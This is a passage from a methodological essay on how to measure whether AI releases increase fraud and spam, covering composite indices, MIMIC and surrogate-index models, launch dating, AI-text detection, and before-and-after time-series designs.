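Neither method can identify what the common factor is. Suppose a researcher has three complaint series and one series of thefts that bank investigators confirmed without relying on complaints. News coverage of scams varies a lot, so the complaint series have a correlation of 0.6 with one another but only 0.1 with the confirmed thefts. Then a launch sets off a wave of publicity. All three complaint series rise by one standard deviation, and the number of thefts stays the same. With the weights scaled to add up to one, the three kinds of index respond as follows:

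| Index | Weight on each complaint series | Weight on confirmed thefts | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Inverse-covariance weights | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| First principal component | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The first component accounts for 56% of the variance in the four series, but it mostly reflects publicity rather than fraud, and the one series that publicity can't affect has almost no weight in it. Inverse-covariance weights do better here, but they would do worse if the complaint series moved together because fraud was rising and falling. Correlations alone don't show whether publicity or fraud is moving the complaint series, so the researcher has to know something about how the counts arise.

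### Latent-variable models and the shadow economy

Economists have met this problem before, in trying to measure work and trade that people hide from the tax authorities. Many of them use a MIMIC model (short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes"). It treats the hidden activity h as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes, and connects it to observed data with two sets of equations:

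h_t = γ_1x_1t + … + γ_mx_mt + ζ_t

y_jt = λ_j h_t + ε_jt.

The x's are supposed causes, the y's are indicators, and ζ and ε are errors. In *Long-Run Estimates of the Global Informal Economies*, Asllani, Dell'Anno and Schneider (2024) fit a model of this type to 152 countries. Their model has twelve causes, such as tax revenue and self-employment, and four indicators, including the share of workers in insecure jobs. In a study of AI, use of a new tool could be a cause and fraud reports an indicator.

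The difficulty is that h has no natural unit. Doubling h and halving every λ fits the data equally well, provided that the γ's double too. So does reversing all the signs, which turns a cause that increases the hidden economy into one that shrinks it. The researcher must therefore fix one coefficient by hand, often at +1 or −1. The model then produces an index, which the researcher converts into a percentage of national income with an outside estimate for some base year:

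size in year t = size in base year × h_t / h_base.

Scaling an outside estimate by the ratio of two index values can go badly wrong if the index's zero point is arbitrary. If the outside estimate puts the hidden economy at 20% and the index rises from −2.0 to −1.8, the ratio is 0.9 and the estimate falls to 18%. Adding 10 to every index value turns the same rise into one from 8.0 to 8.2, and the estimate increases to 20.5%.

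In 2010, Schneider and two co-authors published estimates for 162 countries in which nearly all shadow economies grew between 1999 and 2007. In a revised version with the same estimated coefficients, nearly all of them shrank. They attributed the reversal to a switched sign in the calibration.

Breusch (2005), in *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, examined three applications, found the method "subjective and pliable in practice", and concluded that it was unfit for the purpose. Dell'Anno and Schneider replied in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*. They defended their choice of sign by arguing that the opposite sign would imply that higher taxes reduce the shadow economy, which contradicts well-known theory and evidence. That may be a sensible way to choose a sign, but a researcher who uses it can't then present the effect of taxes as a finding.

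Asllani and colleagues answer some of the criticism by tying their index to national accounts and to labour statistics on informal work, and by allowing some causes to affect indicators directly as well as through the hidden economy. A study of AI would need that second change to account for AI-written complaints. But Asllani and colleagues acknowledge that economists have not agreed on how to calibrate the index. They at least have official estimates to calibrate it to, whereas no agency publishes a comparable estimate of AI-enabled fraud. A MIMIC model calibrated to the FTC's estimate for fraud of all kinds would have the same sixfold uncertainty.

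### The surrogate index

The weights could instead come from past data on the outcome that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this approach for outcomes that take years to appear, such as the effect of job training on later employment. The surrogate index is the expected value of the true outcome Y, given the short-term indicators S and background characteristics X:

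surrogate index = E[Y | S, X].

Estimating a treatment's effect on the true outcome from indicators takes two datasets. The first contains the treatment and the indicators but not the true outcome. The second contains the indicators and the true outcome, and the researcher uses it to estimate how well each indicator predicts that outcome. If the relationships are linear, the estimated effect is the sum of each indicator's change due to the treatment multiplied by that indicator's regression coefficient.

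For fraud, the second dataset might be several years of surveys that ask a random sample of people what they lost, including those who never complained. Suppose that in those years, 1,000 extra complaints a month predicted $3 million in extra losses, and 100 extra refunds by banks predicted another $2 million. If a launch adds 2,000 complaints and 50 refunds, the estimated effect is

2 × $3 million + 0.5 × $2 million = $7 million a month.

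Without the surveys there are no coefficients, so the researcher has to choose weights by judgement or by correlation. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), people who run experiments at technology companies also use the term more loosely, for a single short-run metric multiplied by a conversion factor. The Consumer Federation of America's use of a multiplier of 7.1 for unreported losses is a similar calculation.

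The method requires three assumptions. First, the researcher must have estimated the effects on the indicators correctly, which depends on the study design rather than the index. Second, *surrogacy* requires that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the indicators. It fails if a new tool lets scammers steal more from each victim without changing the number of complaints or refunds. Third, *comparability* requires that the indicators predict the outcome in the new data as they did in the old. If half of the 2,000 extra complaints come from people who would not have complained before a chatbot could write the letter for them, the true effect is closer to $4 million than to $7 million.

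Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes for one site, Riverside, and learned the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes from three other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a similar success in business, where estimates from the index soon became indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. In both cases, the researchers could eventually compare their estimates with the true outcome.

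An index that has predicted well in the past can still be wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how an unobserved factor that affects both the indicator and the outcome can distort the index, so that the indicator may even improve while the outcome gets worse. For example, complaints and losses may have risen together for years because fraud increases both. A campaign that teaches people to recognise and report scams would raise complaints and reduce losses, but the index would wrongly show an increase in losses.

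Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, failed partly because this kind of relationship changed. Its engineers had searched 50 million search terms for the best matches to only 1,152 data points, and had to discard unrelated terms that follow the same seasons as flu, such as those about high-school basketball. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figure. A likely reason is that Google's search engine began suggesting further searches in 2011 and, in 2012, began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. With these changes, the same amount of flu could produce more flu searches.

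Official figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu better than Google's estimates did, but combining the two worked better than either alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who analysed the failure, stress in *Twitter* (2014) that such problems are not inherent in the use of big data. Regular recalibration could have corrected much of the error, because the US health authorities kept publishing the number that Google was trying to predict. A fraud index could drift just as far unnoticed unless someone keeps running the victim surveys after the launch.

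### Predicting a pattern instead

The alternative to an index is to keep the indicators separate and write down, before looking at the data, which ones a capability should move, in which direction and how soon. The list should also include negative controls, which are indicators that the capability could not plausibly affect but that share a reporting channel with the others. If a negative control moves too, something has probably happened to the channel.

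Voice cloning is software that imitates a particular person's voice from a recording. An obvious criminal use is the family-emergency scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money immediately. Suppose a cheap cloning tool comes out, and the agency that collects complaints records the type of scam, how the scammer made contact, and the date of the incident. A researcher could compare what the tool should do to the complaints with what other explanations would do:

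| Complaints about | Cloning tool | General news about scams | News about cloned voices | Cheaper phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls from a "relative" | up | up | up | up |
| The same story by text message | no change | up | no change | no change |
| Calls from a "tax office" | no change | up | no change | up |
| Goods that never arrived | no change | up | no change | no change |
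| Emergency calls received before the launch | no change | up | up | no change |

All four explanations predict a rise in emergency calls, the result most likely to make headlines, so the other rows are needed to distinguish them. Voice cloning wouldn't help a caller posing as a tax official, because the victim doesn't know the official's voice, whereas cheaper calls would help both that caller and one posing as a relative. News about cloned voices is harder to rule out because it affects the same complaints as the tool. But it should also prompt people to report calls they received months earlier, which the tool can't have caused.

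The prediction also needs a time limit. The researcher might expect fake emergency calls to rise within three months, since criminals already know the trick and only have to change the voice. Calls that imitate a company's director might take longer, because the criminals first have to learn who can approve a payment. A rise that began before the launch would count against the tool being the cause, and one that began two years later would be poor evidence for it.

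A prediction of "no change" in a control should also have a numerical threshold, set in advance. For example, a change of more than 5% could count as a failed prediction. The control should be steady enough for a change of that size to stand out. If complaints about emergency texts normally vary by 30% from one quarter to the next, a flat quarter is weak evidence that the reporting channel was stable. A control can also change because of the tool itself. If scammers switch from texts to calls, complaints about texts fall because of a spillover from the tool, not a reporting problem. Complaints about undelivered goods are a useful second control because people running fake shops are less likely to make that switch.

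Even a perfect match would not rule out explanations missing from the table. For example, a leak of phone numbers that showed who was related to whom would also raise emergency calls without raising the other indicators. The researcher could then check whether a growing share of victims said they had recognised the voice. Some victims presumably thought they recognised the voice when the caller was a human impostor too, so the change in the share matters more than its level.

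### Which is better evidence

For a specific capability, a predicted pattern is usually better evidence than an index. The index in the first example was zero whether the four movements came from chance, one tool or four unrelated causes. Averaging discarded the differences between the indicators, which could have helped to tell these explanations apart.

An index is more useful when the indicators are versions of the same measurement. If ten banks each count confirmed emergency scams among their own customers, a voice-cloning tool should raise all ten counts, while much of the error in each count is specific to that bank. Averaging the counts reduces this error, so the average can clearly show an increase that any one count may be too noisy to show. An index can also help estimate total harm if victim surveys or a similar source can supply the weights, but it still won't identify which capability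 was responsible.

Averaging within the predicted groups combines the two approaches. Suppose the indicators that should rise go up by an average of 0.8 standard deviations and the negative controls by 0.2. The difference of 0.6 needs only one test, and it removes any publicity effect that moved both groups equally. If the list is fixed before the launch, this difference averages zero when nothing has happened, whereas choosing the signs afterwards produces an average of 0.8 by chance alone.

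## Dating the release and showing that people used it

The calculations so far depend on two assumptions, that the launch date is known and that people used the tool once they could. Both need checking, because one launch usually has several dates, sometimes months apart, and uptake can lag behind all of them.

### One launch, several dates

| Date | What changes | Suits a study of |
|---|---|---|
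| Announcement | Expectations and publicity | Share prices, public opinion, surges in reporting |
| Limited preview | A few selected people get the tool | Those people only |
| Public app | Anyone can use the tool by hand | Help-seeking, schoolwork, small-scale scams |
| Programming interface | Other software can call the model | Spam, bots and other automated use |
| Price cut or free version | Heavy use becomes affordable | Anything sent in bulk, and users who would not pay |
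| Open weights | Anyone can download the model and alter it | Uses that the developer would block |
| Launch in a given country | People there get access | Differences between countries |

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compiled a calendar of model releases to study share prices. Their notes list several models that came out in stages. Microsoft offered Phi-4 as a preview in December 2024 and opened it fully in January 2025. OpenAI released the small versions of GPT-5.4 twelve days after the main model. The later date may well be better for a study of spam, where the cost per message matters.

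A company can also announce a feature months before most people can use it. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it demonstrated a live voice mode that users did not yet have. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared posts about chatbots in 20 Reddit communities before and after each major release. After GPT-4o, the share of posts describing a gap between what users expected and what they got rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme in the data. OpenAI gave most paying users the new voice mode only in late September, and those in the European Union had to wait until October. A study of voice scams that used 13 May as the launch date would therefore have started measuring the tool's effects more than four months before most paying users had it.

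One model, DeepSeek-R1, has two rows in the stock-return calendar. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and US share prices reacted a week later. Borri and colleagues use the earlier date in their analysis. This is safer because a researcher who dates a release by when the outcome moved is bound to find an effect on that date.

Some of the effect can also arrive before the release, because of leaks and rumours. Borri and colleagues ranked US companies by how closely their shares followed growth in AI use, then compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth around 29 major releases. Between five days before a release and about five days after it, the top fifth gained roughly 3.5 percentage points more than the bottom fifth. Of that difference, 1.7 percentage points came from launch day onwards, so about half had built up beforehand. Investors may have heard that a model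 was coming, or may still have been reacting to another company's release the week before.

Rumours matter less for fraud, since a criminal can't write emails with a model that is only rumoured, but leaks of the model itself do matter. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. For most uses outside research, the launch date is therefore the date of the leak. If the start date is uncertain by a few weeks, a researcher can leave those weeks out of both the "before" and the "after" period.

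Slow uptake distorts the estimate more. Suppose the share of scammers who use a tool grows linearly from zero at launch to 40% two years later, and the effect on fraud is proportional to that share. Average uptake over the first six months is 5%, so a study of those months would find an eighth of the effect that exists after two years. Fraud would also rise gradually, with no jump at launch. An immediate jump, such as the 1.12 million extra weekly reports that Luu and Samuel estimated after ChatGPT's launch, is therefore harder to attribute to the tool unless offenders adopted it almost at once.

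### What a coincidence in time is worth

Suppose fraud reports jump one week, and an analyst looking for a reason notices that a company released a new model ten days earlier. How surprising is that? If n releases a year fall at random, the number that land within 14 days of an arbitrary date (a window of 29 days, counting the date itself) has an average of 29n/365. The chance of at least one is

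1 − exp(−29n/365),

which is about 91% for 30 releases a year.

Borri and colleagues' calendar covers 725 days, from 11 March 2024 to 5 March 2026. It lists 29 releases from the five companies they class as frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from others.

| Releases counted | Number | Per year | Chance that a random date is within 14 days of one |
|---|---|---|---|
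| Frontier providers | 29 | 14.6 | 69% |
| All providers | 65 | 32.7 | 93% |

The formula predicts that 69% of the period lay within 14 days of a frontier release. Counting the days directly gives about 73%, so the formula is not far off, even though companies watch one another and plan around conferences rather than releasing models at random.

These percentages limit how strong the evidence from a nearby release can be. The chance of finding a release near the jump is at most 100% if a release caused it, and still 93% if none did. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that a release was responsible by at most 1/0.93, or 1.08, which barely changes them. Counting only frontier releases raises this maximum to 1.46. Requiring the release to fall on the day of the jump or in the 14 days before it lowers the 93% only to 74%.

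A match is stronger evidence if the researcher chooses the release before seeing the data. A jump on a random day of those 725 would fall within 14 days of one particular release only 4% of the time, so a match multiplies the odds that the release caused the jump by up to 25. This calculation accounts only for chance, though. It doesn't rule out another cause in the same fortnight, such as a new toll-road scam or a redesigned complaint form.

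Narrowing the window to one day on either side would also help, because it would cut the chance of a coincidence with any of the 65 releases to 24%. Share prices can react that fast, but few kinds of fraud or lost work could.

The outcomes that take longer to appear need longer windows, and these fill up with other releases. Rahimzadeh and colleagues set the window for each company by the shortest gap between its own releases, to limit overlap:

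| Company | Days compared on each side of a release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25 |
| OpenAI | 46 |
| Anthropic | 55 |
| Meta | 64 |
| Google | 104 |
| xAI | 131 |

For OpenAI they used the second-shortest gap, because GPT-4.1 and o3 had come out within days of each other. This rule separates a company's releases from each other but not from its competitors' releases. Google's window around Gemini 2.5 runs from December 2024 to July 2025, and the stock-return calendar lists eight releases by the other four frontier providers in that period. Rahimzadeh and colleagues excluded posts that also mention another company's models. This removes direct comparisons, but a user who thinks less of Gemini after trying a rival may not mention the rival.

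A release that looks isolated in the calendar may have had others close to it. The calendar shows no frontier release in the 77 days before OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. However, it omits Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released two days before GPT-5, and OpenAI's own open-weight models, which came out the same day as Opus 4.1. Grok 4 and Kimi K2, from companies outside the frontier five, had appeared in July. Any count of releases includes only those that somebody thought important, so the percentages above are probably too low.

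### A launch is a bundle

Several things can arrive together even on a well-isolated launch date. Claude 4, released in May 2025, had the most favourable reception of any model in the Reddit data, with the share of positive posts rising by 5.3 percentage points and the share of negative posts falling by 10.5. But Anthropic opened its programming tool, Claude Code, to the public at the same time, after a preview with a waiting list. Rahimzadeh and colleagues read 100 earlier posts on the themes that then faded and 100 later posts on the themes that grew. Claude Code was mentioned in 13 of the earlier posts and 64 of the later ones. Choosing themes because they had changed exaggerates the contrast, but the tool was clearly a large part of what people liked, and its effect can't be separated from the model's using the launch date.

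A launch can also remove an older model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and negative posts rose by 10.3 points. Many of the complaints were about losing GPT-4o. If OpenAI had kept both models available, GPT-5 might have been received quite differently.

A launch-date estimate measures the combined effect of the model, its price, the product around it, the publicity and anything the company withdrew at the same time. This is the right quantity for some purposes, since a regulator deciding whether a release did harm may not need to know which part caused it. But a claim about a capability, such as "voice cloning increases fraud", requires evidence that separates the effect of that capability from the rest.

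One way to isolate a capability's effect is to find a release that adds that capability and little else. The delayed voice mode for GPT-4o comes fairly close, because the model and its text chat were already on the market. The delay also helps, because the demonstration in May publicized AI voices before the mode was released, so any rise in reports of voice scams that summer can't have come from the new mode. A further rise in October would be more suggestive, though o1-preview could also have contributed, since OpenAI released it less than two weeks before the September rollout.

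The alternative is to compare outcomes that need the capability with outcomes that don't. For voice cloning, these could be fake emergency calls and fake emergency texts. Other parts of the release, such as a price cut, should affect both. This works less well for general skills such as fluent writing. Almost any fraud can make some use of it, so there is no obvious outcome that requires it or is unaffected by it.

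### Usage logs

If a researcher can measure uptake, it can replace the simple division into before and after:

indicator in month t = earlier trend + β × uptake in month t + error.

Here β is the change in the indicator for each unit of uptake. This approach is weak because uptake usually rises smoothly, as do many other things. A spurt or a pause in uptake is more informative than years of steady growth because fewer other trends would share it.

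The most direct evidence comes from the companies that run the models. Borri and colleagues used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. The records show each anonymous account's daily use of each model. Weekly use grew nearly 1,400-fold, from 11.4 billion tokens (fragments of words) at the start of 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, and the growth was not concentrated around any single release. With logs like these, researchers can tell whether customers moved to a new version within days or waited for a price cut. The logs also record the country, so researchers can date uptake separately in each one.

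OpenRouter's token counts are a poor guide to how many people use AI. The share of tokens from requests in which the model operates other software rose from almost zero to about half, and one such program can use more tokens in an afternoon than a person typing questions uses in a year. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's traffic, so some of its growth presumably came from customers who had previously used AI elsewhere. Borri and colleagues warn that its customers are probably more technically skilled than most. Counts of visits to a chatbot's website have the opposite bias, since they include casual users but exclude anyone who reaches the model through other software.

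### Spam written by language models

For text, a researcher can look for signs of AI in the writing itself instead of asking who used the tool. The largest such study of malicious email is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The security company Barracuda supplied hundreds of thousands of emails for the study, which its systems had caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

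AI-text detectors make mistakes in both directions. Let p be the true share of AI-written emails, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of human-written emails that it flags wrongly. Then

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

The launch date is used to estimate f. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that the team assumed people had written practically all emails sent before ChatGPT came out, so anything the detector flagged in that period counted as a false alarm. To estimate s, Hao and colleagues generated their own emails with language models. They tried three detectors and took their main figures from the most precise one, which makes the results conservative.

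They estimated that by April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages. According to Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, AI's share of spam rose steadily from November 2022 to early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July of that year. AI's share of business email compromise messages reached just over 10% in July 2023 and was only a little higher almost two years later.

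Gradual uptake should produce a slow climb like this one, which is hard to explain as a flaw in the detector. The coincidence calculation is a reason not to attribute the March 2024 jump to a particular release. Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March, and the stock-return calendar lists four more releases that month, from Cohere, xAI, Databricks and AI21. Any of them could have caused the jump, and so could a single large spam operation that started using a chatbot that had already been available for a year.

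How far to trust the levels depends on whether the detector's error rates stayed the same. The false-alarm rate comes from 2022. If human spammers have since begun to use grammar checkers, or to copy phrases from AI-written messages, more of their emails will look artificial. With invented numbers and a detector that catches 80% of AI-written emails, the estimates would change as follows:

| Flagged share | Estimate if f = 2% | Estimate if f = 10% |
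|---|---|---|
| 42% | 51% | 46% |
| 12% | 13% | 3% |

The same drift lowers the high estimate by a tenth and the low one by more than three quarters. The finding that AI writes a large part of spam is therefore fairly robust, but the figure for business email compromise is much less so. The catch rate can also drift. A detector trained on older models may miss text from newer ones, which could account for some of the fluctuation since mid-2024.

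The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda caught. If its filters stopped 90% of human-written spam but only 70% of AI-written spam, and 51% of the caught spam was AI-written, then AI wrote about 57% of all spam sent.

None of this shows that AI has increased the amount of spam. The total is unchanged if spammers only had a chatbot rewrite messages they would have sent anyway, and has roughly doubled if every AI-written message is an extra one. The emails' contents suggest at least some rewriting. Barracuda reports that AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer errors than human ones but conveyed no more urgency, and that some were reworded copies of one another. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategy. Reworded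 copies could still get more spam past the filters, so AI could increase the amount delivered even if spammers use it only for rewriting.

### Counting telltale words

A detector judges each document. Excess-vocabulary methods skip that step and estimate the share of AI-assisted writing in a whole collection, from words that chatbots overuse. The researcher projects how many documents would have contained such a word if the earlier trend had continued, and subtracts:

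excess = observed share − projected share.

If 3% of documents would be expected to contain at least one word from a list and 15% do, then people used AI to help write at least 12% of the documents, provided that nothing else made the words more popular. The true share is probably higher, because plenty of AI-assisted text contains none of the listed words.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues applied this method in 2025 to more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They estimated that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, with "delves" among the most conspicuous words. The method needs no examples of AI writing and no false-alarm rate, which removes two of the weak points in the spam study. It is still an interrupted time series of word counts, so it has the usual problem with the counterfactual. New topics bring new words, so Kobak and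 colleagues separated words of style from words of content. But style changes too, as people pick up expressions from what they read. Authors who know that "delves" looks suspicious will also delete it, so the estimate can fall while use keeps rising.

Spam would be a harder case than abstracts because a reliable projection needs years of fairly stable text. Scientific writing changes slowly, but one spam campaign can make an odd phrase common for a week.

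### What offenders say, and which accounts companies ban

Neither method works for the parts of a crime that leave no text with the victim, such as writing malicious software or planning how to move stolen money. To study these, researchers have looked at what offenders tell one another. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web discussion forum, for 32 AI-related terms. They found 83 mentions in the 58 months before ChatGPT's launch (1.4 a month) and 1,019 in the 35 months after it (29.1 a month), about a 20-fold increase in the monthly rate.

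The ratio is less reliable than it appears. Data collection ran from February 2018 to January 2026, so it covered 38 months after the launch, which would make the increase about 19-fold. More importantly, the search terms include names of products that did not exist before the launch, such as "ChatGPT", which alone accounts for 375 matches. Sundriyal and colleagues also did not adjust the monthly rates for total activity in the nine communities, which varied between about 250 and 7,500 posts and comments a month.

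The hacking community has 682 of the 1,102 mentions, while the one devoted to exploiting banks has three and the one for laundering money has five. Both of these communities are small, but at the forum's average rate they would have had about 19 and 33. Their first mentions came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's launch. If mentions indicate use, a study of bank fraud that covered only the first year after the launch would have been too early.

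But how often people discuss AI may be a poor guide to how much they use it. A post that mentions ChatGPT may come from someone who uses it daily, someone asking what it is, or someone selling a worthless "criminal chatbot" to beginners. A fraudster with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the staff of a scam centre in South-East Asia have little need for an English-language forum. AI terms appear in only 0.3% of the posts and comments, which could mean that there is almost no use or that use is too routine to mention.

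Developers have better evidence because they can see what a suspicious account asked for. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts behind a fake-job scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in several languages. A case like this shows that actual offenders used a specific product for a known purpose, which forum posts and detectors cannot show.

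Bans have the same enforcement problem as takedowns when used to measure how common such use is. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it does not report how many accounts it examined or missed. The date of a ban does not show when uptake began, since the operators may have been using the model for a week or for two years. Bans also miss offenders who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they have no account.

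## Before-and-after designs around a launch date

A researcher with a launch date but no comparison group can still compare an indicator with its own past. An interrupted time series usually does this with a straight-line trend:

Y_t = β0 + β1 × time_t + β2 × after_t + β3 × time since launch_t + error_t.

Y_t is the indicator in week t, and time_t is the number of weeks since the start of the data. The variable after_t is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. Time since launch is 0 until the launch and then increases by 1 each week.

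| Coefficient | Meaning | What a causal reading assumes |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Level at the start of the data | The count measures the same thing throughout |
| β1 | Weekly change before the launch | The same straight line would have continued |
| β2 | Jump at the launch | Nothing else shifted the level around that date |
| β3 | Change in the weekly trend afterwards | Nothing else bent the trend later |

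The estimated effect h weeks after the launch is β2 + β3 × h, so even a small β3 matters in the long run. If the launch immediately adds 100 reports a week and β3 is −4, the effect falls to 60 after ten weeks and reaches zero after 25. A tool that people take up slowly should produce a β2 near zero and a positive β3.

### Noise, seasons and the length of the window

Weekly counts tend to stay high or low for several weeks running, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A series of this kind contains less information than its length suggests. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is ρ and fades steadily with distance, n weeks determine an average about as precisely as

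n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent weeks would. With ρ = 0.6, 95 weeks are worth about 24, and the textbook standard error of the average is half what it should be. Researchers can correct for this by modelling the correlation explicitly, as ARIMA models do, or by using standard errors that allow for it.

Seasonal changes are a particular problem for studies of ChatGPT because OpenAI released it between Black Friday and Christmas, when online shopping and the scams that target shoppers presumably rise every year. To separate the effect of the season from that of the launch, a researcher needs data from at least one earlier December, and preferably several.

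A two-week window leaves little time for other events to interfere, but ordinary noise may hide the effect. A two-year window has more data, but the straight line has to hold for much longer. Economists call the design regression discontinuity in time, after a method that compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the pass mark in an exam. The economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson warned in 2017 that the analogy is weaker than it looks. A researcher studying an exam can get more data by finding more people near the pass mark, but more data on a launch usually means including weeks further from it, when other causes have had time to act. Flexible curves fitted to such long windows can also bend near the launch and create a false jump. Researchers can check whether suspiciously many candidates scored just above the pass mark, but they have no such check for dates, even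 though companies choose when to launch and users may change their behaviour in advance.

The econometrician Francis Diebold (2017) considers it comparatively easy to attribute a break in the data to an event when the window around it is very narrow, as with share prices. With wide windows, the researcher has to model the periods before and after the event well enough to rule out every other cause, which he calls "very challenging, but not hopeless".

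### Forecasting the counterfactual

A Bayesian structural time series replaces the fixed line with a forecast. In its common form, the model is

Y_t = μ_t + season_t + b × x_t + error_t

μ_(t+1) = μ_t + δ_t + noise

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + noise.

Here μ_t is the current level, δ_t is the current slope, and x_t stands for other series that the launch does not affect. The researcher fits the model to the data from before the launch, then simulates thousands of ways the series could have continued. Subtracting these from the actual counts gives a range of estimates of the effect.

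The straight line in an interrupted time series is the special case in which the level and slope have no noise of their own. Allowing for that noise makes the forecast's uncertainty grow with time. If the level's random changes from one week to the next have a standard deviation of 100 reports, they alone contribute a standard deviation of 200 to the forecast after four weeks and 700 after 49. Random changes in the slope add further uncertainty.

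Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, checked the method against a randomised experiment. An advertiser showed Google ads for six weeks in 95 of 190 US market areas, chosen at random. The experiment's estimate was 84,700 extra clicks. Brodersen and colleagues then combined the 95 areas into a single series and discarded the areas without ads. Using only searches for terms related to the advertiser's industry as x_t, they estimated 85,900 extra clicks, a rise of 21% (95% interval 12% to 30%). In the areas without ads, where the true effect should have been zero, they estimated a rise of 2% (−6% to 10%).

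That success depended heavily on x_t, the searches for the industry's products. These searches reflected shifts in demand that past clicks could not have predicted, and a single advertiser was unlikely to affect them. Without such a series, the method can only extrapolate. It also works best over short periods. In simulations by Brodersen and colleagues, accuracy declined as the forecast got longer, and much faster once the relationship between the series became less stable.

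### Malicious addresses and crypto scams after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel fitted the interrupted time series equation to two weekly series. The first comes from AbuseIPDB, where server administrators report internet addresses that have attacked their servers. It contains 464,190,074 reported addresses from 1 January 2022 to 29 October 2023. The site publishes only the latest 30 days, so they recovered the older data from the Internet Archive. The second contains 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams on Chainabuse, from 1 January 2021 to 10 October 2023.

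| Estimate | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (β0) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before the launch (β1) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the launch (β2) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in weekly trend (β3) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

ChatGPT came out about 48 weeks into the first series and 100 weeks into the second. The projected levels at that point are

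3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110 ≈ 4,608,000

529 + 100 × 4.214 ≈ 950,

so the jumps amount to about 24% and 76% of what the earlier trends would have led one to expect.

On AbuseIPDB, a weekly decline of 16,670 offsets about 783,000 of the 1.12 million jump over 47 weeks, leaving the count only 6% above the projection. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial beside the jump. It is not statistically significant, so it may not be real, but the data don't establish a lasting effect either. On Chainabuse, the gap above the projection widens from 722 a week to about 1,170 by the end.

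The Chainabuse totals are also inconsistent. In a regression of this kind, the fitted values must add up to the same total as the data. They do for AbuseIPDB, to within about 2%, but for Chainabuse they add up to roughly 163,000 reports, far short of 281,115. The regression apparently used only some of the reports or counted them differently, and Luu and Samuel don't explain the difference.

The size of each jump shows how quickly offenders would have had to adopt the tool. If a share *a* of all offending comes from people who adopt the tool at once, and the tool multiplies their output by *m*, the total rises by *a* × (*m* − 1). For a rise of 24%, adopters must account for 24% of all attacks if they double their output, or 8% if they quadruple it. For the Chainabuse jump, the corresponding shares are 76% and 25%. ChatGPT launched as a web page into which users typed by hand, and OpenAI did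 not let other software call its model until March 2023. The AI-written share of the spam that Barracuda caught took more than a year to climb.

The equation also dates a jump much less precisely than it seems to. Suppose the AbuseIPDB count was flat throughout 2022 except for a permanent rise of 1.64 million four weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Fitting the equation with a break at 30 November would give a jump of 1.12 million, an earlier trend of about +15,700 a week and a change in trend of about −15,700. These are close to the published estimates. Repeating the regression with the break at each of the other weeks would show whether 30 November fits better than nearby weeks. Luu and Samuel report no such test, whereas Ibrahim and Zaki ran their Reddit study at 66 placebo dates.

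The AbuseIPDB data contain only one December, and it falls after ChatGPT's launch, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of Christmas. The Chainabuse data contain one earlier December, which is better but still leaves only one year for comparison.

Reports to AbuseIPDB cover anything from web scraping to attacks that flood a server with traffic. Much of this activity comes from programs that scan the internet automatically, which a chatbot would not obviously help. Companies can also connect their security systems to the site and report automatically, so one large new contributor could raise the count with no change in attacks. The total of 464 million is more than a tenth of all possible addresses under IPv4, the internet's older numbering system, so it presumably includes many addresses several times.

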